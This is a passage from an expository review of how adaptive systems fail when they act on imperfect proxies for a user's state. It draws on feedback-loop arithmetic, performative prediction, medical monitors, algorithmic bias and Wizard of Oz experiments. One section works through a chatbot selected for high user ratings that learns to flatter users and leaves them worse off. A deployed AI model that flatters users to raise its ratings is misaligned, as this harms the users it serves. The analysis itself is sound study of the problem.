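A system with a biased sensor moves the user to a stable state that is off target. A system that mistakes the direction of the problem can push the user further from the target with every step, as when it classes a bored learner as overwhelmed and makes the exercises even easier. This can also happen when the estimate is correct, if the user has reached a point where strengthening the intervention reverses its effect.

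Suppose each action moves the user by a fraction $k$ of her current distance from the target, and goes the wrong way with probability $p$, independently each time. A right step multiplies the distance by $1-k$ and a wrong one by $1+k$. On average, one step multiplies the squared distance by

$$(1-p)(1-k)^2 + p(1+k)^2 = 1 - 2k(1-2p) + k^2.$$

This is below 1, so that the expected squared distance shrinks, only if

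$$k < 2(1-2p).$$

The average improves fastest at half that limit, $k = 1-2p$. An estimator that is right 70 percent of the time has $p=0.3$, so $k$ must stay below 0.8 and works best at 0.4. At 60 percent accuracy, the limit falls to 0.4 and the best value to 0.2. At 50 percent, every step size makes the average worse. A system with a mediocre estimator can therefore still help if it takes small steps, but can do harm if it takes large ones.

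After five steps at 70 percent accuracy, the expected squared distance is 0.42 times its starting value with $k=0.4$ and 2.5 times with $k=1$. With $k=1$, a single right step puts the user exactly on target, and in this simple model she stays there. After five steps, 99.8 percent of users have reached the target, so a monitor that tracks the median user would show complete success. The remaining 0.24 percent, about one in 400, have had five wrong steps in a row and are now 32 times as far away as when they began, which accounts for the entire increase in expected squared distance.

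The bound is easy to break by accident, because $k$ depends on the user as well as the designer. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* calls it a *gain error* when the response to a given change in stimulation is steeper or flatter than expected. Suppose an estimator is right 80 percent of the time and the designer chooses the best value for it, $k=0.6$. For a patient who responds twice as strongly as expected, $k$ is 1.2, which is exactly at the limit, so on average the corrections bring her no closer.

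### When the same error repeats

The calculation assumed that each error was independent of the last. Now suppose the estimator gets some users wrong every time. With $k=0.5$, each wrong step multiplies the distance by 1.5, and five of them multiply it by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. Two systems can have the same accuracy at each step and very different results:

| After five steps with $k=0.5$ | Errors independent | Errors persistent |
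|---|---|---|
| Steps in the wrong direction | 20% | 20% |
| Users misread all five times | 0.03% | 20% |
| Expected squared distance, relative to the start | 0.12 | 11.5 |

In the second column, four users in five are nearly on target and the fifth is 7.6 times as far away as before. Both systems are 80 percent accurate, so a validation study that reports only accuracy can't distinguish them. It would also have to report how the errors are distributed across users and over time.

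Independent errors are a poor assumption for most proxies. If everyone has the same threshold, a trainee with an above-average resting heart rate may be classed as stressed in every session. A terse writer who hides distress today will probably hide it tomorrow. Chemical sensors also make errors that last. *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system* fitted a model to glucose readings and found that the remaining errors were occasionally all positive or all negative for a given person. Newer sensors may hold a calibration error for longer. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*, note that patients wear such sensors for 10 to 14 days without recalibrating them, whereas earlier error models covered only the 12 hours between two calibrations.

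Taking more readings doesn't help much when they all share the same bias. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 20, averaging 100 readings reduces the error to about 2. But if every reading is also 40 too low, the average is still about 40 too low, and its small scatter makes it look trustworthy.

A designer can limit the damage by capping the number of actions a system takes in a row. An epilepsy implant described in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* delivers at most five consecutive treatments while its detector keeps signalling a seizure. It then stops until the signal has cleared and a new detection occurs. The device can apply this limit without detecting its own error, because the limit depends only on whether the treatments have had the expected result.

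### Actions that move only the proxy

The faults so far began in the sensor or the estimator, but a policy can also create a sensor error. Suppose the training program responds to a fast pulse by telling the trainee to breathe slowly. Her heart rate falls by ten beats per minute, but her stress stays the same. From then on the program underestimates her stress by the equivalent of ten beats per minute, as if the sensor had developed an offset, and it may raise the difficulty because she appears to have recovered. The estimator could have been accurate in every test before release, because nobody in those tests was following the program's breathing instructions.

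*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) simulates a version of this in which people change the proxy on purpose. A bank uses credit records to predict who will default on a loan. Applicants respond by adjusting the features that count against them, such as the number of open credit lines, without changing their actual chance of default. The bank then retrains its model on the altered records, and the applicants adjust again. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, but never settled when they could change them a lot. The credit records were real but the applicants' responses were simulated, so the experiment shows what such behaviour can lead to, not how common it is.

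### Retraining on the system's own record

Developers often retrain a model when its performance drifts, and the easiest source of new labels is the system's own log.

The chatbot company from before has 200 distressed users, and its estimator detects 180 of them. Counsellors contact everyone the system flags and correct the false alarms. Nobody contacts the rest, so the log records the 20 missed users as not distressed, and the company trains the next model on that log. If each new model finds 90 percent of the kinds of user labelled as distressed in its training data, the second model finds 162 of the 200 distressed users, the third 146 and the fifth 118. The company still measures a sensitivity of 90 percent in every round, because the users whom earlier models missed are labelled as not distressed.

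Without the counsellors, the labels would be the old model's classifications, which a new model can copy perfectly. If the old model gave a user a 51 percent chance of distress, her label would say only "distressed", and the new model would learn to give her a chance of nearly 100 percent.

Even accurate labels can mislead if the system's actions helped to produce them. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts, and they analyse a simple case with a biased coin. Their example is easy to adapt to the training program. Suppose 70 percent of a group of trainees would drop out if the program made no prediction about them. When the program predicts a high risk, it sets easier exercises, which bore the trainees. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50 percent adds a fifth of a point to the real risk.

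The first model, trained on old data, predicts that 70 percent of trainees will drop out. The program acts on this prediction, and 74 percent drop out. The developer retrains the model, which then predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent drop out. With further retraining, the prediction converges on 75 percent, where it matches the actual dropout rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*. The model is then perfectly calibrated, even though five of every hundred trainees drop out because the program acts on its predictions.

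A developer who chose the model with the smallest prediction error would do even more harm. That model predicts an 83 percent dropout rate under the formula in *Performative Prediction*, and about 77 percent of trainees then drop out. The prediction is too high, but it moves the dropout rate closer to 100 percent, where individual outcomes are easier to predict than they are near 50 percent. This reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

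Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, it can oscillate forever. Suppose that a prediction of trouble always leads to help, and the help always works. The next model trains on data that show no trouble and predicts none, so the help stops and the trouble returns. The model after that predicts trouble again.

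*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a stronger reason to distrust calibration here. It proves that a model can meet a very demanding standard of calibration on the outcomes it causes and still have the largest possible prediction error under the same measure of performance.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

Medicine has the clearest examples of such loops because its outcomes are easy to count. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict how long each patient will live, and treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer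 receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the two groups are equally large and that, when everyone received treatment, 60 percent of patients with slow tumours and 40 percent of those with fast tumours survived six months. Without treatment, only 20 percent of those with fast tumours survive. A common measure of a prediction model is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 before the hospital uses it to 0.71 afterwards. The model looks better because survival among patients with fast tumours has halved, which widens the difference between the groups.

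A falling AUC can be a sign of benefit for the same reason. If nobody received treatment before and doctors now treat the patients at high risk, a treatment that works will bring those patients' risk closer to everyone else's and make them harder to distinguish. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, a rising AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on whether the old policy was to treat everyone or no one and whether the predicted outcome is desirable.

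They also prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated once it guides treatment, then for every kind of patient either the treatment hasn't changed or changing it made no difference. A stress estimator that triggers helpful interventions should therefore become miscalibrated as a predictor of later stress. Their proofs cover a single yes-or-no feature, a single treatment and an old policy that was the same for everyone. They support the result with mathematics and simulations, but no patient data.

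Retraining a model can entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 percent chance of survival, and the hospital offers the machine only to patients above 10 percent. These patients don't get the machine, and they die. The model, retrained on their deaths, gives similar patients a 0 percent chance. If the machine improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save them.

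The reverse also happens. A model warns that a patient's blood pressure will drop within six hours, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure holds, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models that prompt the most effective interventions may appear the least accurate, so clinicians may stop trusting them. These examples are also illustrations without measured results.

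When doctors expect a patient in a coma to do badly and withdraw life support, the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that doctors can't learn from a mistaken prognosis in these cases, because it leaves the same record as a correct one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the point to self-confirming predictions that don't change the outcome. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but acting on it removed the only way to find out.

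### Choosing whatever scores best

Optimisation adds a further problem, because a search for actions with a high score finds errors in the score as well as real benefits. Suppose a company tries 100 versions of its chatbot and keeps the one with the highest average user rating. Each version's average rating is the sum of the real benefit to users and an unrelated error. Across the versions, the benefit and the error each follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points.

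The winner will score about 14 points above average, but its real benefit will be only about 7 points above average. A high total is as likely to owe its height to the error as to the benefit, so on average each supplies half. In general, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{variance of the benefit}}{\text{variance of the benefit} + \text{variance of the error}}.$$

This loss is fairly harmless. The company still ends up with a better chatbot. If the error was due to chance, the company can also discover the exaggeration by collecting fresh ratings for the winner, which will average about 7 points above the rest.

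The problem gets worse if the versions also differ in how much they flatter the user, and flattery raises ratings without helping anyone. If flattery varies as much as the other two parts and is unrelated to both, the winner's score rises to about 17 points above average, but its real benefit falls to about 6.

Flattery may also replace useful criticism. Suppose flattery varies twice as much as the benefit, and the two have a correlation of −0.75. The winner again scores about 17 points above average, but its users are now about 3 points worse off than with an average version. Fresh ratings would show a gain of about 12 points in both cases, because flattery works on new users too. As with any improved proxy, the company would have to measure the benefit separately to notice the harm.

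This problem is commonly known as Goodhart's law, which *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* gives as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The arithmetic suggests a weaker claim when no version can influence the errors, since the rating is still half as good as it appears. The law applies in full once the system can choose actions that affect the measure and work against the goal.

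### Neuroadaptive overfitting

A system that keeps adapting to its user runs this kind of search continuously, with the user's responses as the score. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, September 2026) proposed the term *neuroadaptive overfitting* for the failure that can result. The paper concerns brain-computer interfaces, which decode neural signals into text or movement and increasingly use AI to complete what the decoder only partly recovers.

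Suppose a paralysed user composes sentences through such an interface, and a language model offers completions. She accepts a fluent sentence that is not quite what she meant, because correcting it is tiring. The system counts the quick acceptance as a success and offers more completions like it. Her speed rises, and her sentences gradually move away from what she wants to say. In formal terms, as the assistance adapts, a short-term measure $P$ improves while a durable goal $G$, fixed in advance, gets worse:

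$$\Delta P > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \Delta G < 0.$$

Nagarajan adds two conditions. The assistance must change over repeated use in response to signals from the user, so a fixed policy that helps too much is only "over-assistance". The decline must also come from the assistance and not from decoding errors alone. Researchers could test the second condition by holding the decoded signals constant and varying only the assistance. In rehabilitation, they could withdraw the help afterwards and measure how much the patient can still do.

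The proposed remedy is a supervisory layer that chooses between fast, guarded and slow assistance. It completes words when the evidence is strong and little is at stake, shows alternatives when the evidence is weaker, and asks for confirmation or hands back control when a mistake would be serious. But the layer relies on estimates of the user's fatigue and the system's own uncertainty. If the decoder misreads a user with high confidence, the layer would choose fast assistance when it should slow down.

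The paper proposes an idea and reports no data. It cites studies in which changing a decoder altered users' effort but hardly changed their performance. These studies make the failure plausible, but the paper doesn't show a system in which a short-term measure rose while a durable goal fell. Much of the idea is the improved-proxy fault under a new name. The paper does add a useful requirement, that the system adapts, because an adaptive device can pass every test before release and develop the fault only through months of use with one person.

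## Validation studies: how well proxies track the state

A validation study compares a proxy, or an estimate based on it, with a better measure of the same state. Ideally, no system acts on the estimate during the study, because its actions could change the state being measured. The comparison is only as reliable as the better measure. A volunteer who signals with her hand is certainly awake, but a questionnaire about stress or workload is itself a proxy.

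### Emotion read from faces

Software that reads emotion from a camera image assumes that each emotion has its own facial expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) challenged this assumption in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. According to Northeastern University, where Barrett works, they examined evidence on adults in urban Western cultures, children and infants, people blind from birth, and people in remote cultures. The way people express anger, fear or sadness varied considerably between cultures and situations, and even between people experiencing the same incident.

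In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett estimated that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. The essay *Darwin Was Wrong* cites meta-analyses that put the figure at about 35 percent for people in urban cultures. By either figure, a program that equates scowling with anger would miss at least 65 percent of angry moments. It would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they are concentrating or have gas. Some people may still scowl reliably when angry, so a system trained on one user might do better with her than with people in general.

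Many studies of expression ask untrained people to pose emotions, who may be bad at it. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tests this possibility with photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 categories of emotion, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Another group judged the photographs with and without the scenarios, and their judgements depended on the context. The reference labels are raters' judgements of what a scenario would make someone feel, so the study doesn't show what a spontaneous emotion looks like.

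There is also evidence that faces carry a good deal of information. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This is compatible with what Barrett and colleagues found, because a pattern can be real across tens of thousands of videos and still be too weak to classify one person's face at one moment, which an adaptive system has to do.

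### From known users to new ones

Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies that used machine learning to estimate cognitive workload, the mental effort a task requires. Average accuracy was 85.6 percent in 44 studies where researchers trained and tested their models on the same people, and 80.3 percent in 13 where they tested the models on new people.

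The difference of about five points is only a rough guide to how a model performs on new users, because it compares studies with different tasks and sensors, and nobody retested the same models. The low scores are more informative, with accuracy below 80 percent in 54 percent of the studies on new users, compared with 27 percent of the studies on known users.

A change of task can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a change of user. Das and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhao and colleagues in which a classifier was 95.3 percent accurate within one level of task difficulty, 72.2 percent accurate across difficulty levels, and 53.8 percent accurate across tasks.

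People's bodies respond to effort in different ways, so a model can score well by learning how the people in its training data respond. One study in the review used movement, skin conductance, skin temperature and heart rate, and reported an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.9998 out of 1. But the researchers trained and tested the model on a single person, so the score doesn't show how well it would work for anyone else. The best accuracy on new users, 98.7 percent, came from ten male volunteers doing a simple memory task.

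Part of the loss on new users may come from the labels. In 41 of the 75 studies, the labels came mainly from task difficulty or performance. A label based on difficulty assigns the same workload to everyone who does the task, although the "hard" version may overwhelm a novice and bore an expert. A model trained on the novice and applied to the expert then has to predict a label that means something different. As Fairclough warned about emotion, a model trained on such labels may learn to recognise the experimental condition instead of the person's state.

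In 2019, McKendrick and colleagues tried to improve on labels based on task difficulty alone by using a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each person's ability together. According to Das and colleagues, the Rasch-based labels gave better predictions and helped the predictive model transfer to other people and tasks.

Another 21 studies (28 percent) relied on self-report, typically a questionnaire completed after the task. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate the workload they experienced. If a participant rates a ten-minute task as hard, every second of the recording gets the label "hard", including the minutes she spent waiting. A model trained on such labels may distinguish hard sessions from easy ones without being able to detect the moment when someone needs help.

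Few of these models have had to detect that moment. Only seven of the 75 studies (9.3 percent) tested a live loop with people in it. In 64 others, the researchers proposed an adaptive system but didn't build one.

### Pilots who erred on the record

A large drop on new users is not inevitable. In *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025) recorded nine male commercial pilots multitasking on a tablet. The pilots worked in a laboratory and, while someone else flew the plane, in level flight and in spirals at twice normal gravity. The reference labels came from the tablet's log of errors, such as failing to acknowledge an alert within five seconds.

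Classifiers used one second of data to tell errors from other moments. With EEG, accuracy was 89.2 percent in the laboratory and 87.8 percent in the air, or 86.8 percent in the air when the researchers tested each pilot with a model trained only on the others. Eye tracking reached 82.5 percent, but only four pilots could wear the glasses. Heart signals are easy to measure, but their accuracy was 51.5 percent, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. McGuire and Moshfeghi suggest that the physical demands of flight affect the heart too strongly.

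The label is unusually reliable because a computer can record an error directly, which it can't do with a hidden mental state. But the brain reacts within about half a second of an error, and the researchers chose one-second windows partly to capture this reaction. The classifier may therefore recognise that a pilot has just made a mistake without detecting the overload or inattention that led to it.

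The test also used as many moments with errors as without. If pilots erred in 2 percent of seconds, the reported results would imply that only about one alarm in eight was correct.

### An index of consciousness that fell in awake people

Patients under general anaesthesia often receive a muscle relaxant that paralyses them, so a patient who wakes during surgery may be unable to move or speak. To reduce the risk of waking in this state, anaesthetists can use a monitor that converts electrical signals from the forehead into a number from 0 to 100. On the bispectral index (BIS), the best-studied version, the target for general anaesthesia is a value below 60.

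In 2003, Messner and colleagues tested an early BIS monitor on three members of their own team, whom they paralysed while awake. The index fell from 96 or 97 to minimum values between 9 and 64. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* points out that they kept no record of the raw EEG, so nobody could check whether the brain signal itself had changed.

Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten anaesthesia providers, two muscle relaxants and two newer versions of the monitor. An inflated cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm, so the volunteers could still answer questions with that hand. Their answers showed that they were awake, which gave the researchers a reference label that is hard to dispute.

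The commentary *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the index fell to a median of 66 with the muscle relaxant suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium. Those medians are above the range for anaesthesia, but the lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers' readings stayed below 60 for several minutes. The index returned to its starting level only after the volunteers could move again. The full EEG did not change, except that the signals from muscles and eye movements disappeared.

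Electrical activity from the muscles of the face and scalp overlaps with the higher frequencies of the EEG and tends to raise the index. A muscle relaxant removes this activity but leaves the patient awake. Muscle activity and wakefulness normally occur together, so an index that partly measures muscle activity would look accurate in any study of people who can move. It fails in paralysed patients, who have no other way to show that they are awake.

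Two later studies replayed the recordings to other monitors, so nobody had to be paralysed again. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2023), the monitor's main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. In *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025), the index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19. All the results come from the same small group of volunteers, so they are better evidence about the monitors than about how patients vary.

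*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* also presents the case for BIS. In at least six clinical trials that allowed muscle relaxants, BIS monitoring reduced the number of patients who were aware during surgery. Two of these trials compared BIS with a different alarm, so they had no true control group. Researchers who reconstructed the BIS algorithm found no sign that it uses muscle activity deliberately. In other studies, a relaxant barely changed the index in people already anaesthetised.

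That last finding doesn't answer the objection, because an anaesthetised person probably has little muscle activity left to lose. The trials are stronger evidence, but they measure the average benefit across patients, very few of whom ever woke. A monitor can prevent awareness by prompting doctors to deepen a light anaesthetic and still misread the rare patient who is already awake and paralysed. The commentary proposes a trial that would test this directly by comparing surgery with and without monitoring, under deep muscle relaxation throughout. Until someone runs it, Schuller and colleagues' advice not to base doses on the index alone seems sensible.

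### Health cost in place of health need

American health systems run programs that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Many select patients by using software that predicts their medical costs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider it for other patients above the 55th.

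The researchers compared the scores with each patient's number of active chronic conditions and with measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software treated the two groups as equally needy, although the Black patients were considerably sicker.

The software predicted cost with almost no racial bias. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 the following year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this to unequal access to care and to differences in how patients and the health system interact. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients. Leaving race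 out of the data doesn't help, and this software had already left it out.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data, changing only the outcome that each one predicted. They looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs due to this group | Share of this group who were Black |
|---|---|---|
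| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original software's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of Black patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No hospital made that change, so the increase indicates only the size of the disparity.

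Doctors did little to correct the scores, though they could see the patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

This study examined a score that was already in use, so the program could have improved the health of the patients it selected. The researchers ran several tests to rule out a large effect of this kind. Their reference label counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients had less access to care, the count probably missed more of their illnesses, and the true gap would be wider. The study also measures need, but the hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most, and they may not be the patients with the greatest need.

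*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a proxy for illness. That is right for a check that averages over all patients, because sicker patients cost more on average. But comparing cost with illness separately in each group is also a conventional check, and it exposed the error. The same check on the chatbot company's distress estimator would compare estimated with actual distress separately for terse and effusive users.

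### A misreading that may belong to the label

A powered prosthetic leg should detect whether its wearer is about to climb stairs or keep walking on level ground. In *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration*, Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan (2025) tested whether sensors could detect this in five people with above-knee amputations and implants that anchor the prosthesis to the bone. The participants walked a course with level ground, stairs and a ramp while sensors recorded activity in the remaining thigh muscles, leg movement and pressure under the heel.

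The researchers trained a classifier for each person, then tested it on 15 more rounds of the course. Participants wore their usual unpowered legs, and only the experimenter could see the predictions, so errors didn't affect their walking. The average error was 5.7 percent on recorded data and 11.6 percent in real time. The real-time figure counts only the moments around a change of movement, which are harder to predict. Individual real-time averages ranged from 1.2 to 23 percent.

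The experimenter set the reference label by pressing a key just before the participant moved onto a new surface. Software then shifted the label to the next moment when the heel touched the ground or the toe left it. A prediction counted as correct only if it came no more than two of these gait events before the label or three after it. If the experimenter pressed the key too early or too late, a prediction at the right moment could fall outside this window and count as an error.

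To check for misplaced markers, Ahkami and colleagues widened the window to four gait events before the marker and five after. The error rate fell for every participant and every type of transition, so they concluded that misplaced markers had caused some of the apparent misclassifications.

This is plausible, but with a wider window, predictions that really were late also count as correct. When participants went from walking to climbing stairs, the classifier recognised the change an average of 1.07 seconds after the critical moment. A powered leg that switched so late would probably be little help with the first step. It is unclear from the analysis how much of the improvement came from fixing the labels and how much from accepting late predictions. Pressure sensors in the stairs could settle the question, because they would record each transition without relying on the experimenter's reactions.

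The study also tested the signals separately on the recorded data. Muscle signals, which should be closest to what the wearer intends, gave an error of 25 percent. Motion sensors gave 8 percent, and both together gave 5 percent.

### States that a classifier has no class for

The prosthesis classifier had one class for level walking, four for going up or down a ramp or stairs, and none for standing still. It made predictions only when a heel touched the ground or a toe left it. If a wearer stopped halfway up the stairs, the classifier would continue to classify her as climbing. Ahkami and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since people often stand still.

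Psychological states are hard to list completely, but many classifiers divide all the probability among the classes they have. If a training program's classifier has only the classes "stressed", "bored" and "engaged", it will assign a grieving trainee to one of them, possibly with high confidence. That confidence means only that one class fits better than the other two. A validation study won't reveal the mistake if all its participants were stressed, bored or engaged.

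A system's errors can put the user into a state the system doesn't recognise. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* (Grissmann, Zander and colleagues, 2017) analysed EEG recordings of 15 people playing a game in which they pressed buttons to rotate letters. Each letter's colour indicated how far it would turn. After the players had practised for about half an hour, the game began to break this rule in up to 30 percent of trials, so they felt they were losing control.

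In the trials that broke the rule, brain activity shifted towards the left front of the head. Grissmann and colleagues think the players may have been angry and trying to regain control. They traced part of the change to an area near the regions that plan movement, which supply signals to brain-computer interfaces that detect intended movements. Zander and Jatzev had earlier found that such an interface performed worse when users lost control of it. An interface could therefore misread a command, upset its user, and then misread the next command because she is upset.

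The 2017 study supports only part of this account. The researchers didn't ask players how they felt during the game, and the brain pattern has other possible explanations. They also didn't test whether a classifier could detect the state. Their analysis of where the signal came from used data from nine people, and they call it exploratory. The case for a missing class is still strong, because the earlier work found a drop in performance and the game reliably changed the brain signal.

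Adding a "loss of control" class would help with this state but not with others that the classifier has no class for. Designers can't list everything a user might feel, so a classifier also needs a way to indicate that none of its classes fits.

### When no reference is secure

When a bodily measure disagrees with what people report, its defenders can reply, with some justification, that the reports are wrong. Das and colleagues describe retrospective ratings of workload as coarse, prone to recall bias and too slow to capture rapid changes. People may also have reasons to hide their state. A pilot, for example, might fear for her job if she admits to being overloaded.

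But if self-report is too unreliable to count against a proxy, it can't count strongly in the proxy's favour either. Suppose a workload estimator agrees with people's own ratings 80 percent of the time, and the ratings are right 85 percent of the time. If the estimator corrects all of the ratings' mistakes, its true accuracy is 95 percent. If it repeats them all and adds its own, its accuracy is 65 percent. The agreement rate is the same in both cases. The five-point gap between known and new users in the workload studies is small compared with this 30-point range.

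One response is to combine references, and Das and colleagues recommend labels that draw on performance, physiology and self-report. This works best when the references fail for different reasons. Faulty memory can distort a self-rating and an easy task can hide overload in the performance record, but neither problem is likely to affect both measures. Including physiology is riskier when the estimator also uses physiological data, because the label and the estimate may then share errors.

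Researchers can also create cases in which the state is known and the proxy should mislead. The experiment with muscle relaxants did this by removing muscle activity from people known to be awake. Similarly, researchers could test a stress estimator on calm people climbing stairs, or a distress estimator on contented users who write tersely or quote sad song lyrics. These tests can't show how accurate an estimator is in daily life, but a failure is informative even without a gold standard.

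Without a secure reference for stress, a developer can still claim that a stress score predicts users' ratings if it agrees with them 80 percent of the time, but that agreement doesn't establish that the score detects stress. The claim also depends on the period the reference covers. If the chatbot company's questionnaire asks about the past two weeks, it can support a claim that the model identifies people who have had a bad fortnight, but not that the model can identify who is distressed tonight. The company needs evidence of the latter before it uses the model to change an answer or send someone to a counsellor.

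## Controlled experiments: misreadings and proxy rewards introduced on purpose

A validation study can show how often an estimator is wrong, but not how its errors affect users. To find that out, some researchers build systems that make mistakes at a chosen rate. In these *Wizard of Oz* studies, participants usually believe that sensors are controlling the task, but the experimenters have decided in advance how often the system will be right. *Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation* (Novak, Hass and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such experiments and adds a new one.

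### Games that disobey on schedule

In 2014, Novak, Nagle and Riener put a version of the game Snake online. Between rounds, players said whether they wanted the next one to be harder or easier. The program followed their choice in a preset share of rounds, from 50 to 100 percent, and did the opposite in the rest. *Measuring the Effect of Classification Accuracy on User Experience* (Geršak, McCrea and Novak, 2016) reports that when the program followed their choices more often, players were more satisfied with the adaptation (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match) but had hardly any more fun (0.10). The analysis left out the more than 40 percent of players who dropped out, many more of them at the lower accuracies. The people who stayed with an inaccurate game may have been the ones who enjoyed it anyway.

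Geršak and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 110 people, who wore a skin sensor that was switched off. Each person played seven rounds, and the game followed between two and six of their six requests. Afterwards they answered questions on a screen or on paper, including whether they would recommend the adaptation for practical use:

| Requests the game followed | Would recommend it (screen, 85 people) | Would recommend it (paper, 25 people) |
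|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 of 6 | 43.8% | 40% |
| 4 of 6 | 47.3% | 40% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.2% | 80% |
| 6 of 6 | 87.5% | 80% |

Geršak and colleagues conclude that players need an accuracy of at least about 80 percent. The jump between four and five requests is large, but nobody played at an accuracy between 67 and 83 percent, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Each figure in the paper also comes from only about five people. The game had no option to keep the difficulty the same, so a player who was happy with her level had to request a change, and even a game that followed every request could move her away from it.

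The laboratory study did find a link between accuracy and fun. The correlation was 0.53 for participants who answered on paper and 0.21, which was not statistically significant, for those who answered on screen. Geršak and colleagues trusted the paper answers more. But the first 85 participants used the screen and the last 25 used paper, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy* (McCrea, Geršak and Novak, 2017), 80 people wore an EEG sensor and played two seven-minute sessions with different classification accuracies. The players could now ask for no change. Satisfaction and fun both rose with accuracy. When the two sessions differed greatly in accuracy, players could usually tell which had been more accurate, but they were poor at judging the accuracy of a single session on its own.

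Accounts of this experiment disagree about the smallest difference in accuracy that players could notice. Novak and colleagues report that players couldn't reliably distinguish 83.3 percent from 100 percent. Darzi, McCrea and Novak (2021), in *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame*, cite the same experiment for the claim that players miss differences of less than 10 points. That claim is an extrapolation, because the accuracies tested were 33, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100 percent, all more than 10 points apart. The experiment is evidence that players notice a gap of 50 points, but whether they notice a gap of about 17 is unsettled.

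### What another ten points of accuracy does

The 2023 study used a task more like work than play. Novak and colleagues had 112 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick, reset warning lights and follow radio instructions, all at once. The students wore sham heart and skin sensors and went through a sham calibration of an eye tracker that recorded nothing. Every minute, the program paused so the students could say whether they wanted the task harder, easier or unchanged. The experimenters told them the answers would be used only to check the system, but the answers and a fixed schedule determined every change.

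Each student completed three 11-minute sessions. Accuracy was 50, 60, 70 or 80 percent in the first session and rose by 10 percentage points in each later one. For about half of the students, every change in difficulty was one level on a ten-level scale, and for the rest it was three levels. For scheduled errors, the program did the opposite of what the student had requested, or moved the difficulty in a random direction if the student had asked for no change.

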